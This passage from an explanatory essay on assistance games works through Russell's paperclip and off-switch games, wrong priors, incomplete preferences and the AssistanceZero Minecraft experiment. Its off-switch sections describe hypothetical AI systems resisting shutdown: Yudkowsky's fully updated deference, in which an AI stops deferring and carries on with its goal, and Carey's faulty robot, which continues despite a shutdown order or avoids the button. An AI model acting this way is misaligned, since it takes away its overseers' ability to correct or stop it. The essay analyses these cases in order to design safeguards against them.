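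One suggestion is to make robots that are easier to teach. Simulations of the kitchen game in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, in which the robot's model of the human could be wrong, give some support for this. When the human was pedagogic, the pair cooked the right dish more than 90 percent of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she was literal, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40 percent if she did.

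### When the human cannot correct a literal robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a literal robot can leave the human with no way to get what she wants. In their block-building game, the human places one of the last two blocks, then the robot places the other. The two blocks make either an L, with one on top and one at the side, or a shape with both at the side.

Suppose that the robot gives the other shape a prior probability of b. A literal human who wants that shape always puts her block at the side, and one who wants an L does so half the time. If the robot sees a block at the side, its posterior for the other shape is therefore

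2b / (1 + b).

Assuming a more rational human does not raise this figure, because a perfectly rational literal human who wants an L is still indifferent between her two moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It occurs whenever every move that is best for one goal is also best for another.

If b is below one third, the posterior is below one half, so the robot responds to a block at the side by putting one on top, which makes an L. If the human puts her block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes an L. The human therefore cannot get the other shape if she wants it.

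Harriet avoids this trap because Robbie's prior is uniform, so she can get any of his three batches by making the matching move. With a different prior, she might not avoid it. Suppose Robbie thinks a paperclip is worth either 52¢ to her, with 95 percent probability, or 90¢. The literal choice is two paperclips in both cases, so he learns nothing from it. His average stays at 53.9¢ and he makes 50 of each. If the true value is 90¢, she ends up with $51.80 instead of the $82.80 she would have had if he had made 90 paperclips. They could solve this with a code in which she makes one of each if the value is 52¢ and two paperclips if it is 90¢. The code would cost her 4¢ when the value is 52¢.

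In the block game, a pragmatic robot interprets a block at the side as meaning the human wants the other shape, so the human can get either shape whatever the robot's prior.

One round of best responses finds this solution, but there can be a tie when b is below one third. If the literal robot never made mistakes, a human who wanted the other shape would have no reason to prefer either move, since both would lead to an L. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac break the tie by having her expect some mistakes. The players gain a point for each correctly placed block and lose one for each misplaced block. With b at 20 percent, placing a block at the side is better for her by 0.92 points if she expects the literal robot to respond to it with its less favoured move about a third of the time. If she expects this only about once in 800 times, the advantage shrinks to 0.0025 points, which a perfectly rational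 human would still act on but a real one might not.

The same scoring lets us put the two games next to each other, again with b at 20 percent:

| Human and robot | Paperclip game | Block game |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | $69.27 | 2.0 points |
| Pedagogic human, literal robot | $69.27 | 1.6 points |
| Literal human, literal robot | $69.00 | 1.6 points |
| Literal human, pragmatic robot | $69.00 | 1.2 points |

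The block game supports both sides. Milli and Dragan's ranking holds, and a robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching now loses 0.4 points. But a robot that wrongly assumes she isn't teaching also loses 0.4 points, and the human can make up for only the first error. A literal human who wants an L may put her block at the side and get the wrong shape from a pragmatic robot, but she could have got the L by putting the block on top. If the robot is literal, a human who wants the other shape can't get it by placing her block differently.

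Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach. At a prior of 20 percent, the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of people teach, and at a prior of 10 percent, 78 percent must teach. In Milli and Dragan's teaching group, 70 percent of people fitted the pedagogic model better. If that share of people taught, the pragmatic robot would do better at any prior between about 13 percent and one third. This assumes that teachers follow the model exactly, which the people in Milli and Dragan's data did not. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so they have not shown that real people would use the control it offers.

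## What does the game leave out, and does it matter?

Russell's guarantee that Robbie will benefit Harriet holds only if she plays the game correctly. People make mistakes, so suppose that with probability ε she picks one of her three moves at random, and otherwise follows the published rule. Robbie knows ε but can't tell whether any particular move was random.

When Harriet follows the rule, she makes two staples with probability 41/92, and a paperclip is then worth 22.3¢ to her on average. When she picks at random, she makes two staples with probability 1/3, and the average is 50¢. If Robbie sees two staples, his estimate in dollars is therefore

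[(1 − ε)(41/92)(0.223) + (ε/3)(0.5)] / [(1 − ε)(41/92) + ε/3].

Suppose Harriet picks at random with probability ε. If she makes two staples, Robbie should make 90 staples as long as his estimate of a paperclip's value is below 44.4¢, which is true until ε reaches about 0.84. The same limit on ε applies if she makes two paperclips, and if she makes one of each, his estimate is always 50¢. So Robbie should follow her signal even if she picks at random five times out of six. Each percentage point of ε lowers the average total by about 22¢, so if she picks at random 10 percent of the time, it falls from $69.27 to $67.11.

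A consistent mistake can do much more damage. Suppose Harriet has mixed up her two machines, so that she makes staples when she means to make paperclips, and vice versa. If Robbie doesn't know this, the average total is $23.82, about half of what she would get by picking at random. If he knew, he would reverse his replies and the average would be $68.28. Harriet's confusion alone costs her only about a dollar, and Robbie's ignorance of it costs another $44.

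Harriet may also be unable to make what she wants. If she has run out of paperclip wire, she will make two staples whatever she prefers. If Robbie doesn't know about the wire, he will make 90 staples, for an average total of $46. If he knew, he would make 50 of each, for an average of $51.

More evidence helps with random mistakes, which cancel out over many choices, but not with a bias that Robbie has left out of his model. Suppose a paperclip is worth 60¢ to Harriet, but she always chooses as if it were worth 40¢. The longer Robbie watches, the surer he becomes of 40¢. He then makes 90 staples, worth $36, when 90 paperclips would have been worth $54. Mistaking a literal human for a teacher is the same kind of error, because the robot then has the wrong model of how she chooses.

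### Wrong priors and missing concerns

Robbie can also learn the wrong preferences if his prior rules out Harriet's true ones. In Russell's example, Robbie starts out certain that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to her, but the true value is 12¢. If he keeps observing her, he will eventually become certain that the value is 25¢, the closest value his prior allows.

Russell explains how this happens with a trade. Robbie offers Harriet four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. At 12¢ a paperclip, she is right to refuse, because she would be giving up 88¢ for 48¢. But at 25¢, she would be turning down $1.00 for a staple worth 75¢, so Robbie has to treat her refusal as a 25¢ mistake. At 30¢, it would be a 50¢ mistake. If small mistakes are more likely than large ones, 25¢ is the best explanation he has, and each further refusal makes him more confident in it.

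This error does no harm in the paperclip game. Harriet makes two staples, and Robbie estimates that a paperclip is worth about 35¢, the midpoint between 25¢ and 44.6¢. He then makes 90 staples, for a total of $80.96, as he would if he knew the true value. He would do the same even if he were certain of 25¢, because he switches away from staples only at 44.4¢.

Robbie's error matters when the best decision at 12¢ a paperclip, the true value to Harriet, differs from the best decision at 25¢, his estimate. One such decision is whether to trade a staple for four paperclips, which is worthwhile only if a paperclip is worth more than 20¢. Suppose Robbie trades Harriet's 92 staples for 368 paperclips on her behalf. He expects to exchange $69 worth of staples for $92 worth of paperclips, but to Harriet the staples were worth $80.96 and the paperclips are worth $44.16.

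A different wrong prior would do harm even in the original game. If Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth at least 45¢, nothing Harriet makes can bring his estimate below the 44.4¢ threshold for making 90 staples. If Harriet values paperclips at 12¢, she then gets $51.76 at best.

Russell's remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference. Harriet might even pay to have staples taken away, perhaps because she once stapled her finger to a table. Robbie can allow for this with a bell-shaped prior that has no upper or lower limit.

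Other preferences don't fit on a single scale. Russell imagines that Harriet values paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. If Robbie learns her tastes on a Friday and makes 90 staples on Saturday, the staples are worth $18 to her, whereas 90 paperclips would have been worth $72.

Harriet may also care about something that isn't on Robbie's list. In another of Russell's examples, Robbie is working on the climate and knows she may care about sea level, rainfall, hurricanes and several other things. She also cares about the colour of the sky, which nobody thought to include. If turning the sky orange would slightly improve the listed items, Robbie will do it.

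Russell wants Robbie to leave room for an unlimited number of unknown concerns. When Harriet does something that the known concerns can't explain, Robbie should infer that something else matters to her and try to find out what it is. Russell admitted in 2019 that he knew of no working example of such a robot.

In the paperclip game, Robbie can't notice that his model omits something Harriet cares about, because each of her three moves fits some value of θ. He would need to see a choice that fits no value in his range, such as her repeated refusal to trade. A robot that treated those refusals as evidence against its assumptions, rather than as mistakes by Harriet, could discover that its range was too narrow.

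*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) addresses part of the problem for language models. It introduces "open-universe" assistance games, in which the possible goals aren't limited to a fixed list and can change during a conversation. The agent keeps an explicit record, in ordinary language, of what the user seems to want. Across three kinds of open-ended task, this record helped agents act in line with users' preferences. But the agent may still miss preferences that a user never thinks to mention, such as the colour of the sky.

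### Will the robot let Harriet stop it?

Harriet cannot cancel Robbie's batch in the paperclip game, and she would have no reason to, because no item has negative value to her. To study whether a robot would let a person stop it, researchers use a companion model from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide.

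In Russell's version, Robbie is thinking of booking a hotel for Harriet. He believes its net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. Switching himself off is worth 0. If he waits, there is a 40 percent chance that the value is negative and Harriet will stop him. Otherwise she will let him go ahead, and the booking will be worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

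Russell proves that waiting is never worse than acting if Harriet decides correctly and asking her has no downside. Her veto replaces every negative outcome with zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged. Waiting is strictly better unless Robbie is already certain what she would decide.

If Harriet's time is valuable, Robbie should interrupt her less as he becomes more certain about what she wants. He should also defer to her less if she makes mistakes. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car carrying a naughty two-year-old. The car should not let the child switch it off on the freeway.

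We can combine uncertainty and error in the hotel example. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability, whether the hotel is good or bad. In the table, the average value stays at 10 and Robbie's range narrows as he learns more.

| Robbie's range | Value of acting | Value of waiting if Harriet never errs | Error rate at which he stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31 percent |
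| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10 percent |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 | Any |

The more Robbie learns, the less he gains by waiting and the fewer mistakes he will tolerate. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from what she communicates. When she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

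Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the robot's uncertainty about what humans want gives people no lasting protection. His objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot that defers because people know something it doesn't could learn what they know and then act without them. It could also foresee this and resist being switched off so that it can finish learning.

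*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates the objection with an AI that has learned the wrong goal. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. People try to shut it down, arguing that they know the colour and would use plenty of it. The AI asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, and carries on with red paperclips.

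Russell had already asked in his book whether Robbie would eventually stop deferring, and answered "yes and yes", covering two cases. Stopping is harmless if Robbie's prior gives some probability to Harriet's true preferences, because he will become certain of the right answer and she will never want to stop him. But if his prior rules out the truth, he will become certain of something false and stop asking permission.

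In the exchange, Russell objects that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers gave zero probability to everything except a few colours of paperclip. Yudkowsky replies that the AI doesn't have to be certain, because it will stop exploring once it expects to find no more useful evidence. He also thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write would lead the AI to an estimate far from what people value.

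The prior matters because Robbie's uncertainty makes him listen to Harriet only if it includes some possibility that would make her right. Suppose he announces that he will swap her 92 staples for 368 paperclips, and she shouts at him to stop. The trade looks good at every value from 25¢ to 75¢, so he can explain her objection only as a mistake, even if he has learned nothing yet and still treats every value in that range as equally likely.

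Russell also points out that a small error may be tolerable. If Harriet gets at least 99.9 percent of what a perfect robot would give her, she is probably still much better off than without help. But a small error about her preferences can have a large effect on the outcome. If the robot believes a paperclip is worth 25¢ when it is worth 12¢, Harriet loses nothing in the original game but 45 percent of her total in the trade.

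### A mistake in the program

The robot's designers may also get the payoff itself wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and advises the robot. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

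A robot with this error always takes the risky action, because both figures are more than 1. It therefore loses 50 whenever θ is 1. This happens 5 percent of the time overall, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human advises. Letting her tell the robot to shut down partway through doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain more by continuing.

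The proof that robots benefit from deferring doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the robot has the correct posterior for θ and the correct payoff formula. Carey finds that hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order restores a positive average of 0.9, but this fails if the robot can take a route that avoids the button. With a reward for shutting down, a robot that works properly may shut down just to collect it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on a flawless model of everything people value.

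Suppose a programmer makes a similar error in the paperclip game, typing the value of a staple as θ − 1 instead of 1 − θ. Robbie then calculates that a staple is worth between −$1 and $0, and a paperclip between $0 and $1. No value of θ makes staples the better item, so if Harriet makes two staples, he treats it as a mistake. He makes 90 paperclips whatever she does. If a paperclip is worth 12¢ to her, she gets at most $12.56 instead of $80.96.

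Some errors are less serious. If the programmer swaps the two values, so that a paperclip is worth 1 − θ and a staple θ, Robbie still makes the right batch. When he sees two staples, he wrongly infers that θ is high, but he also wrongly believes that a high θ makes staples valuable, so the two mistakes cancel. The earlier error is dangerous because nothing Harriet does can change Robbie's mind.

### Preferences without a price

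The game assumes that Harriet can always say how many paperclips a staple is worth. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop this assumption. They allow a person's preferences to be *incomplete*, meaning that she may be unable to rank two options and yet not consider them equally good.

Suppose Harriet considers any price from 30¢ to 70¢ reasonable for a paperclip, and prefers one batch to another only if it is worth more at every price in that range. Ninety staples are worth between $27 and $63, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are always worth $50 together, so she prefers neither batch. She can't rank her three moves either. If she has to choose, she might make two staples today and two paperclips tomorrow.

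Robbie would respond to two staples by making 90 more, treating an arbitrary choice as a real preference. This may not harm Harriet, since she doesn't prefer the mixed batch. The more serious problem is that he may conclude her judgement is poor. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may reverse her choice when she sees the same options again. A robot has less reason to defer to someone who seems irrational. If Robbie decided that half of Harriet's answers were mistakes, he would no longer wait for her approval in any row of the hotel table.

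This also matters for training language models, because developers commonly show people two answers and ask which is better, without letting them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to learn that a person has no preference between two options, instead of recording her hesitation as an error.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving shutdown *lexical priority*. Robbie first compares its options by whether they obey an order to stop, and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of staples can make up for disobedience. Preferences like this are *non-Archimedean*, meaning one good can matter infinitely more than another. If Robbie instead measured everything in dollars, a large enough gain could outweigh any fixed penalty for disobeying. With staples at 88¢ each, 1,137 of them would outweigh a penalty of $1,000.

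The priority has to depend on what Harriet has asked for, since a robot that always preferred being off would be useless. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is hard to learn from preference data, so engineers would probably have to build it in. Carey's example of a robot that avoids its off button shows that they would also have to cover what the robot does before anyone orders it to turn off.

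In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that a utility function cannot represent values people refuse to trade against each other. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. Robbie should then ask what a good office assistant would do, as well as what θ is. The solution of the paperclip game still holds, because the game stipulates that the payoff is all Harriet cares about. But the objection does count against treating that payoff as a model of human values in general.

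### From one number to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Even if the assumptions were right, a method that works for two moves might be impossible to use on a realistic task. Before 2025, most experiments with assistance games involved about ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero*, which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, describes a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 20,000 possible actions. The pair gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

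The researchers first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to learn both what the human wanted and how to help at the same time. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The program uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose one.

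The assistant also needs a realistic model of the human to practise with. The researchers recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half with an experienced player's help. They then compared eight such models with the recordings.

| Builder working alone | Finished after 3 minutes | Finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25 percent | 80 percent |
| Model that maximizes reward | 79 percent | 99 percent |
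| Model that imitates people | 9 percent | 41 percent |
| Model that imitates people and plans ahead | 26 percent | 75 percent |

The reward-maximizing model is closest to Harriet in the published solution, and it predicted people's behavior poorly. The imitating model predicted individual actions well, but its small errors built up over time. The researchers chose the model that combines imitation with planning.

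With this simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of each house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert helper saved only about four actions. The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. After a practice attempt, each person built the same house four more times, once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. Participants rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

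Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Removing a block, like Harriet making two staples, does a little of the work and lets the assistant learn how to do much more.

These results show that assistance games can work on more than toy problems, but they don't resolve the other objections. The assistant learned a best response to a fixed model of the human, so the researchers didn't have to find an equilibrium or choose between codes. Because every possible goal was an arrangement of blocks, the experiment couldn't test what happens when a person cares about something the designers left out.

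The researchers also sketch how developers could train a language model this way. Each message would count as a move, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that has to finish an unknown task over several messages has a reason to ask questions. It also has less to gain by fooling the user, because the judge knows the real goal.

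*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar "conversational assistance game" to work out when an agent should ask a user what she means. The agent has a fixed model of how users with different intentions talk, and weighs what it could learn from an answer. In the paperclip game, asking Harriet for θ would be worth $17.78 to Robbie if he had no other evidence, but almost nothing once he had seen her move.
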